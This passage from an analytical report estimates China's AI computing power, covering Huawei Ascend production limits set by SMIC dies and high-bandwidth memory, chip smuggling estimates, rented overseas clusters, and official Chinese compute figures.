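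The people making these forecasts have something to gain, since blaming Washington in advance gives them an excuse if their next model is late. But Lau also had reason to play down the rule. He was speaking to investors, who would have preferred to hear that it made no difference, and his company had just prepaid 86 billion yuan in three months for compute, some of it probably abroad.

The rule is a good test of what limits Chinese labs because it came when DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all had plenty of money. If their next models are late, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. If the models arrive on time, the labs either had spare computing power or replaced what they lost.

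Some of that replacement could be bought on China's grey market. To match the planned Aolani cluster with B300 servers from there, ByteDance would have to pay about 85 billion yuan ($13 billion) at October's prices, five times what the hardware costs in Malaysia. ByteDance might be able to afford that, but it would need 4,500 servers, and the largest known smuggling schemes took months or years to move similar quantities.

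Release dates will still be hard to interpret. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same week as the rule but had already finished training it, so the launch doesn't show the rule's effect. Training may also be well advanced for models due in early 2027. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China within days of the rule, which cut the supply of chips a second time. American labs are also trying to stop Chinese labs from training on the answers of American models, which could cause delays unrelated to chips.

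The most informative comparison will be between labs that rent many chips and labs that rent few. DeepSeek relies mainly on chips it owns in China, while Moonshot, if its own forecast is right, depends heavily on rented ones. Both have money, and both face the same halt in H200 sales and the same obstacles to copying American models. If Moonshot's releases slip during 2027 and DeepSeek's don't, the most likely cause is the loss of rented chips. The comparison won't work if BIS grants licences freely before 17 February, because most of the rented clusters would then keep running.

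## Huawei's Ascend: how many chips China can make itself

The US can refuse export licences for chips going to China or Malaysia, but not for chips made in China. It does, however, control much of the equipment and memory that Chinese companies need to make them. Huawei designs the Ascend, and the foundry SMIC makes its logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Packaging companies join the dies to fast memory, and Huawei links the finished chips into large systems. Memory is the main bottleneck in 2026.

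### What Huawei designs

Chip design is Huawei's smallest constraint. Its engineers mostly have to work out the best chip they can build from the dies and memory available. The specifications below come from Epoch AI and *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Speeds for the 910B and 910C are for 16-bit arithmetic, because the 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic and the 910B is half of a 910C.

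| Chip | Logic dies | H100e | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | 0.38 | 64 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 0.76 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 0.5 | 128 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | 2.5 | 288 | 8,000 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, has less computing power than the 910C it replaces and half as much as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei shrank each die from 665 square millimetres to about 400.

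### Logic dies without extreme ultraviolet light

A foundry prints circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by shining light through a pattern. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines that use light of a longer wavelength, and exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns.

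This works, but it is slow and produces less dense chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into finished Ascends takes about eight months, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

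Extra steps also mean more defects, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects are spread evenly,

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of small phone dies, measuring 137 square millimetres, work. At the same defect rate, 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, and 35% of dies the size of the 950's would. The 950's smaller dies would therefore give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

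At that rate, SMIC could make a lot of Ascends. A wafer holds about 140 of the 950's dies, of which 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. To make 1.5 million chips a year, SMIC would need about 5,000 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for such advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

Not everyone agrees that SMIC has capacity to spare. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call its advanced production a more immediate constraint than chip design. They are probably right, but that comparison leaves out memory. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices. That figure covers all its factories, most of which make older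 kinds of chip. A small designer may well be unable to get wafers while Huawei, SMIC's most important AI customer, has enough.

### The 2.9 million dies from TSMC

Huawei has used dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. The United States cut off its access to TSMC in 2020, but Huawei kept getting dies from there through front companies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it received more than 2.9 million of these dies. A 910B uses one and a 910C uses two.

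The best-known front was Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. TSMC's paperwork showed Sophgo as the customer for the dies it made. Engineers later took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die that matched Sophgo's. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities, according to Blablová and Rahman. TSMC says it followed the rules, though in 2025 it faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

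Epoch AI says Huawei spent roughly $500 million on TSMC wafers through Sophgo in 2024. If that paid for all 2.9 million dies, each cost about $170, and the two in a 910C together cost around 2% of the finished board's current price.

TSMC's dies were also enough to supply Huawei for two years. Huawei's entire output in 2024 and 2025 contained roughly 2 million dies. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026, and Huawei's production would have collapsed if SMIC had not been ready by then. But SMIC had expanded, and Huawei had designed the 950 around smaller dies that SMIC could make more reliably. Losing TSMC's dies reduced the performance of each chip more than it reduced the number of chips Huawei could make.

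### How a memory shortage caps finished chips

An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks of memory dies. A 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so

finished 910Cs = the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose Huawei has 3 million good dies and 2 million memory stacks, the number of stacks Patel and colleagues expected China to make in 2026. It would have enough dies for 1.5 million chips but enough memory for only 250,000. More dies would not raise output unless Huawei also had more memory, and another million stacks would be enough for 125,000 more chips.

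Patel and colleagues expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei's production as early as 2025. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips in total.

Until then Huawei had relied on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. In total, Chinese companies acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stacks to run out by the end of 2026.

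Beijing also seems to think the shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on TSMC or lithography machines.

Prices also support this. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT contain the same logic dies, but the PR probably uses slower, more plentiful memory, similar to that in phones. By September 2026 a PR cost just over 80,000 yuan and a DT more than 250,000, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Memory must account for most of the difference. The DT has four stacks of HBM, and in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) a Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E, a recent type. At that price, four would cost about 107,000 yuan, or over 60% of the gap. The broker said a unit had cost several hundred dollars a year earlier.

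The 950PR also helps Huawei cope with its shortage of HBM, because it uses slower memory. It is designed for reading prompts, which is mostly arithmetic, so the slower memory does little harm, and Huawei can save its HBM for chips that generate answers. Huawei will therefore probably make more chips in 2026 than Patel and colleagues predicted. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and expected fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM.

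### CXMT and the decoy processors

China's best hope for its own HBM is CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that the company expected to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026. The article also reports that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like the previous generation. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, notes that CXMT is trying to expand while restrictions keep it from importing critical equipment.

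Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, while Digital Today reports a plan for 60,000, a fifth of CXMT's capacity. Because its yields are so low, CXMT would need nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of usable memory.

Huawei says the 950 uses HBM of its own design, but hasn't said who makes it. Huawei also planned to present a design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A better design would not help much while nobody in China can make it in quantity.

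Huawei still relies on foreign memory. According to Stan, it has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. The 2024 rule bans exports of loose HBM, but whether a packaged chip can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers exploit this gap. One of them designs weak processors that nobody wants. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach good memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong as harmless chips. Couriers carry them across the border in luggage, and workshops heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack on the way. This account comes from unnamed dealers and includes no quantities, so it is little help in estimating how much memory arrives.

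### Packaging

A packaging company joins dies and memory by mounting both on a silicon base with thousands of tiny wires. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this kind of work for decades, and foreign suppliers can still sell them many of the machines, so packaging is not the main limit today. It may become one because Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If one part of a large package fails, the company may lose all the expensive memory in it.

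### Output in 2026

Huawei made about 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Other estimates are much lower. Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 910Bs for 2024. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei itself reportedly expects. It reaches that number by adding up the memory Huawei can get:

| Chip | Source of the memory | Chips | H100e |
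|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The H100e figures in the table are rounded, and Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025, but their total computing power rises by only about 60% because half of them are 950PRs.

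The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and Epoch AI itself allows five months to turn a memory wafer into a finished Ascend. Without those chips, the total would be about 760,000 H100e. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year, which also suggests the 950DT will be scarce.

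By the same method, Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100e in computing power. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Its 880,000 H100e is still seven times what Liang Wenfeng thought a model on the American scale would need, but those chips have to serve the whole country rather than one lab.

Other Chinese designers add a little. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, but its third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as chips became harder to get. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, which designs the Zhenwu accelerators, are testing CXMT's HBM3E. Both compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei supplies 80% of domestic AI compute, which would put the output of all Chinese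 designers at about 1.1 million H100e.

### Four Ascends for one Nvidia chip

Liang Wenfeng estimates that 200,000 Ascend 950s could replace 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, or four for one. The right ratio depends on the work. A 950 does about a seventh as many 4-bit operations a second as Nvidia's B300, which is similar to the GB300, and about a fifth as many 8-bit ones. The 950DT's memory is half as fast as the B300's. Four to one is therefore a reasonable average for a lab that both trains and runs models, if its software uses both makes of chip equally well.

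The extra chips need more electricity. A 910C draws up to 700 watts and a B300 1,200, but matching one B300 at 16-bit precision takes 3.3 of the Huawei chips, so the same arithmetic needs about twice the power. Replacing 50,000 B300s with 910Cs would raise the chips' consumption from 60 to 116 megawatts. This is a drawback, but China can build power stations much more easily than it can make HBM.

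Connecting the chips is harder. Nvidia joins 72 chips in one rack with copper cables, and any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks with optical links. These use more power and fail more often than copper, and each chip exchanges data at less than half the speed of Nvidia's. Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, will join up to 8,192 chips, too many to give every chip a clear path to every other. Chips in the same rack will have fast connections, but data for a distant chip will pass through shared links and may have to wait.

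Programmers then have to keep the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips. This is easier with a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's, because they can put its experts on different chips and send only small messages between them. But Huawei has not published figures showing how well its largest systems handle traffic between distant chips.

Software may matter as much as hardware. On one Nvidia system, switching between two programs for running models changed the output per chip almost fivefold. Nvidia has been improving its software, CUDA, since 2007, while developers complain that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, crashes and is badly documented. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascends, but they could not complete a training run. The Ascend 950 can execute programs in a way closer to Nvidia's, which should make existing code easier to adapt.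 For now, the H100e figures probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do in practice.

### Do export controls backfire?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued for years that the controls help the companies they are meant to hold back. In his view, Chinese labs that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's. Huawei then earns money to spend on better chips, its customers find and fix the faults in its software, and it will one day compete with Nvidia abroad. In 2025 Huang said that China was "right behind us". Nvidia once had 90% of the Chinese market, but by May 2025 Huang put its share at 50%, and he later said it had fallen to zero.

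Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate chip sales for AI servers in China, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Epoch AI thinks that work with Chinese labs could improve Huawei's CANN software faster than Huawei's specifications suggest, although labs still choose Nvidia when they can. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes observers who call the switch to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does.

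SMIC's and CXMT's fast-growing revenues are weaker evidence than they seem. SMIC attributed its third-quarter growth partly to AI-related demand for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, not accelerators. CXMT's revenue rose more than sevenfold in a year mainly because it made more ordinary memory and sold it at high prices during a worldwide shortage. Part of Chinese chipmakers' protection from foreign competition also comes from Beijing, which has kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

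Huang's argument is about the controls on chip sales, which increase demand for Ascends. The controls on equipment and memory limit supply. When demand rises and supply can't, customers pay more for the same number of chips, as happened in 2026. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to increase output.

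Patel and colleagues, who favour strict controls, calculated that Huawei could produce over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it got every advanced die SMIC could make and had enough memory for them all. That is about 3.8 million H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output. SMIC would never give Huawei all its capacity, so this exaggerates the effect of having enough memory, but even half as many chips would be a large increase.

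So far, the production data support the controls on memory and equipment, but they are weaker evidence about the long run, which is what worries Huang. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's chips will also improve, and with Chinese HBM alone Huawei would still make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. But in an optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be far less than Nvidia, but enough for about 100 clusters of the size Liang wanted. If that happens, the money and experience Huawei gained while Nvidia was shut out will have helped.

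Washington could allow more sales of finished chips to China, which would take some customers from Huawei, while keeping the limits on memory and chipmaking machines. That would address Huang's objection, but it would also immediately give Chinese labs more computing power.

### What state money can buy

State money helps Chinese chipmakers buy expensive equipment that is still for sale. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Chinese companies also had time to stockpile, because Japan and the Netherlands often followed new American rules months later or not at all. Some older ASML machines that can make advanced chips were still legal to buy in 2025, and with subsidies SMIC can afford to run them slowly and throw away many dies. SMIC can't buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine at any price, and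 Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines before 2030.

The state has already supported the memory maker CXMT through its hardest years. Hefei's city government provided 80% of the company's first 18 billion yuan and supported it through years of losses, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*. The Big Fund later added $2 billion. Another subsidy would hardly change what CXMT can afford now, since it took in 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Zhang's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). It needs better yields, which take practice and good machines. State policy may even be slowing it down, since TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delay in mass production partly to requirements to use domestic suppliers.

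Huawei could also buy smuggled memory. In a hypothetical scenario from Epoch AI, it smuggles in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, which raises its output to about 11% of Nvidia's. That memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. The Shenzhen broker charges seven to eleven times as much, which would bring the total to at least $300 billion, about three times what all three phases of the Big Fund have raised. Long before Huawei bought that much, the sellers would run out of memory or Samsung and SK Hynix would notice where it was going.

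Packaging is a better use for the money. The machines that bond one die on top of another are mostly outside the export controls, and Huawei plans to use them to stack logic dies in the Ascend from 2030, which would partly make up for SMIC's coarser circuits. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But stacking doubles the number of good dies each chip needs, so the plan depends on SMIC making far fewer defective dies.

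## How much computing power China has in total

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up the AI chips available to Chinese companies through all four routes and got a total of 2.8 million H100e as of roughly the end of 2025.

| Route | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Press reports, an indictment, a simulation |
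| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Shipment estimates, company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Press reports, tenders, a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal purchases is the most certain. Huawei's 1.25 million Ascend chips account for 701,000 H100e of the domestic total. Alibaba's T-Head comes next with 470,000 chips, but these are so weak that they add only 70,500 H100e.

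ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the number of smuggled and rented chips. In this method, the analyst gives each unknown, such as the number of chips in a cluster, a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this many thousands of times. The median result is the estimate, and the spread of results gives the range. This is a sound way to combine guesses, but the estimate still depends on them. News of the Supermicro indictment was enough to raise the median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

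Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of the total. The three foreign clusters with published chip counts (ByteDance's planned one with Aolani, Tencent's in Japan and INF Tech's in Indonesia) add up to only about 121,000 H100e. Most of the rest of the rental estimate depends on how many chips ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor and on a multiplier for unreported deals.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure includes every chip in the world that might be for rent, excluding those American AI labs use, so it is a ceiling. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's estimate of one million is therefore reasonable, but the true number could easily be a third lower.

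ChinaTalk also doubts that labs can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the network delay between China and the data centre. This seems mistaken, since a lab can run the whole job inside one foreign cluster.

The range for the total may be too wide, because its ends come from adding up the four low figures and the four high ones. The total would reach 4.8 million only if all four estimates were far too low at once. If their errors are independent, a 90% range would be very roughly 2.2 to 4 million. However, ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have broken down, and it took Huawei's specifications at face value.

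### A second estimate that gave the same number

A day later ChinaTalk published an estimate by another analyst, Nick Corvino, who based it on the work that Chinese AI systems do. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing.

Corvino first estimated how many chips it takes to serve users. Companies that build Chinese models into their own software need about 50,000 H100e running around the clock, recommendation systems 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial uses 45,000. The 300 million people who only ask a chatbot something now and then need about 1,000. All inference comes to 237,000 H100e. Because demand falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for peaks, he assumed chips installed for inference are busy 55% of the time, which raises the total to 431,000.

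To estimate the computing power used for training, he multiplied the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 by 1.5, because he suspected that Chinese labs understate their use. He then estimated how many training runs of various sizes all Chinese developers carry out, which gave a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster active for four months a year at 80% use supplies 2,336 hours per chip, so that total would require about 128,000 H100e.

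Inference and training together need at least 558,000 H100e. The last step multiplies that by five:

total stock = 558,000 ÷ share of the whole fleet in use

Corvino set the share at 20% to allow for chips that are in transit, in reserve, or in new clusters still starting up. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%, a sensitivity he calls "dire".

The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence. The workload figures alone support only the half million, and the other 2.2 million comes from an assumption about idle chips. With a different but still plausible assumption, the workload estimate could have matched almost any supply-side count between 2 and 5 million.

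The calculation also seems to allow for idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. About 271,000 H100e are busy at an average moment, with 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published result.

A ChinaTalk reader made the opposite objection, that China's official token count would imply 7.3 million H100e. The count was 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to officials quoted by the Fujian government (2026). The reader's arithmetic is correct at the rate Corvino used for business customers, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour.

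But that rate is probably far too low for most of these tokens. To process 140 trillion a day, 237,000 H100e would each have to handle about 6,800 tokens a second. A model with 40 billion active parameters does about 80 billion operations per token, so an H100 could process at most 25,000 prompt tokens a second. The required speed is about a quarter of that, which is feasible if most of the tokens are in prompts rather than answers. The official token count therefore fits anything from a few hundred thousand busy chips to several million, which is too wide a range to work out China's computing power from demand.

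### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

The estimate for smuggling is the most uncertain of the four routes, relative to its size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough of several attempts to measure it, estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate of chips leaving the legitimate trade with an estimate of chips on sale inside China.

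The first begins with a list of known cases from indictments and press investigations. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total.

Epoch AI then reduces the list, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It counts from half to all of the servers in the Supermicro case and from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, then subtracts about another 20% for errors in the reports. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 153,000 H100e.

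The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled chips = chips in confirmed cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud find detection rates of 25% and 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments. Its full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e for this half of the estimate.

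The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI guesses that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, so the total rises to about 146,000. For the months after the H20 ban in 2025, Epoch AI raises the upper limit per dealer because the Financial Times had found a dealer that sold nearly $400 million worth of chips. This estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025.

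Finally, Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving the first somewhat more weight because it uses specific quantities from court documents. The estimates are not fully independent, because three large broker deals appear in the evidence for both.

The table is a simplified version of the calculation. It starts from the 153,000 H100e and gives both halves equal weight.

| Share of smuggling detected | From known cases alone | Averaged with the dealer estimate |
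|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,115,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 656,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 478,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 446,000 |

The known cases alone would allow an eightfold difference between the lowest and highest estimates, but the dealer estimate, which doesn't depend on the detection rate, narrows this to two and a half times. (Epoch AI gives the upper end of its detection range as 80% in the text and 60% in a note, but the difference matters little.) A rate of 80% is hard to believe, because it would mean that investigators with one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia had found four fifths of the trade.

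### Other estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI took its dealer method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023 they had given even odds that the 2024 number would exceed 12,500, and their central estimate rose elevenfold after reporters began looking into smuggling.

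Grunewald and Fist drew part of their evidence from 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call these data "patchy and likely unreliable" because dealers may exaggerate their stock and two dealers may advertise the same server.

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and added its own simulation for 2025, which gave a result in H100e. The CNAS figure is a count of chips, so Epoch AI converted it into H100e to compare it with Epoch AI's own estimate.

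| | Earlier estimate (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The two earlier figures add up to 415,000, but ChinaTalk's total is 452,000 because it counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100, although about a third were probably weaker A100s. For 2025, the estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s. The Financial Times' reporting and the Supermicro indictment support that assumption, so Epoch AI's higher figure is better. Using it in ChinaTalk's count would raise the total from 2.8 million to about 3 million.

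Later evidence mostly suggests that even 660,000 is too low. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research group C4ADS (2026) found further diverted chips in six months of government records and says its count almost certainly understates the true volume. In an interview with Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, Jing Yang of The Information described a $7.5 billion gap in the records of Nvidia's chips that points to intermediaries besides Megaspeed. That is three times the value of all the servers in the Supermicro case, though such a gap doesn't prove that the chips are in China.

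### What 1.5 gigawatts of chips means

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on where AI chips go. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20.

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on the chip model and on whether the figure includes servers and cooling. The table converts 1.5 gigawatts into H100 equivalents (H100e).

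| What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | If all were H100s or H200s | If all were B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and cooling | 1.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Chips alone | 2.1 million | 3.1 million |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure into "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. Data centre capacity usually covers at least the whole server, so the upper row is the safer estimate.

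Even 1.1 million H100e is far above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis' figure includes most of 2026. A later article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), found at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in the trade statistics for 2026. Customs codes don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so the evidence is the price. Machines from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

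If the entire $11 billion was spent on eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, and all of them went to China, it would have bought about 220,000 chips, or half a million H100e. Adding that to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives about 1.2 million H100e, close to the low end of the range that 1.5 gigawatts could represent. Both estimates can therefore be right, provided smuggling in 2026 was at least as large as in 2025. SemiAnalysis keeps most of its data private, so outsiders can check only the part based on trade statistics.

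### China's official figure

The Chinese government publishes its own total. The country had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, Xinhua reported from a study by the National Data Administration. (A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.)

The figure means little without the number format, because most AI chips do about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The study specifies 16-bit. An H100 does about 0.99 petaflops at that precision, so

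1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Someone who took the official figure for 8-bit operations would get only 800,000.

The official figure covers only computing power inside China, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's count without the rented chips. That count is 1.8 million H100e, or 1.4 million if data centres don't report smuggled chips to the authorities, and the official total lies between the two. The official total is better evidence for ChinaTalk's count than the demand-side estimate is, because the government presumably collected its data from data centre operators and not from press reports. It provides no evidence about the rented chips.

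The growth of the official figure is harder to believe.

| Date | Official total (exaflops) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |

The first entry is from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025) by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. The last two come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and Xinhua (2026). The entries imply that China added 800,000 H100e in the second half of 2025, when legal Nvidia sales had almost stopped. Huawei produced less than 600,000 H100e in all of 2025. Smuggled chips and H20s waiting for installation could explain some of the difference, but the authorities probably also began to count data centres they had missed. The increase of about 600,000 H100e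 in the first half of 2026 is more plausible, given what Huawei and its competitors were producing by then.

### An eighth, a tenth or a twentieth of the world

People arguing that export controls work often say that China has about 5% of the world's AI compute, or less than 5% of what the United States has. ChinaTalk says China has more than an eighth of the world's. These claims differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. The table adds up ChinaTalk's figures one group at a time.

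| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| and other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| and smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| and chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row matches Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that Chinese companies owned "just over 5%" of the world's compute, excluding smuggled and rented chips. The third row is close to Epoch AI's later estimate from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The last row is ChinaTalk's "eighth", though the figure is nearer a seventh.

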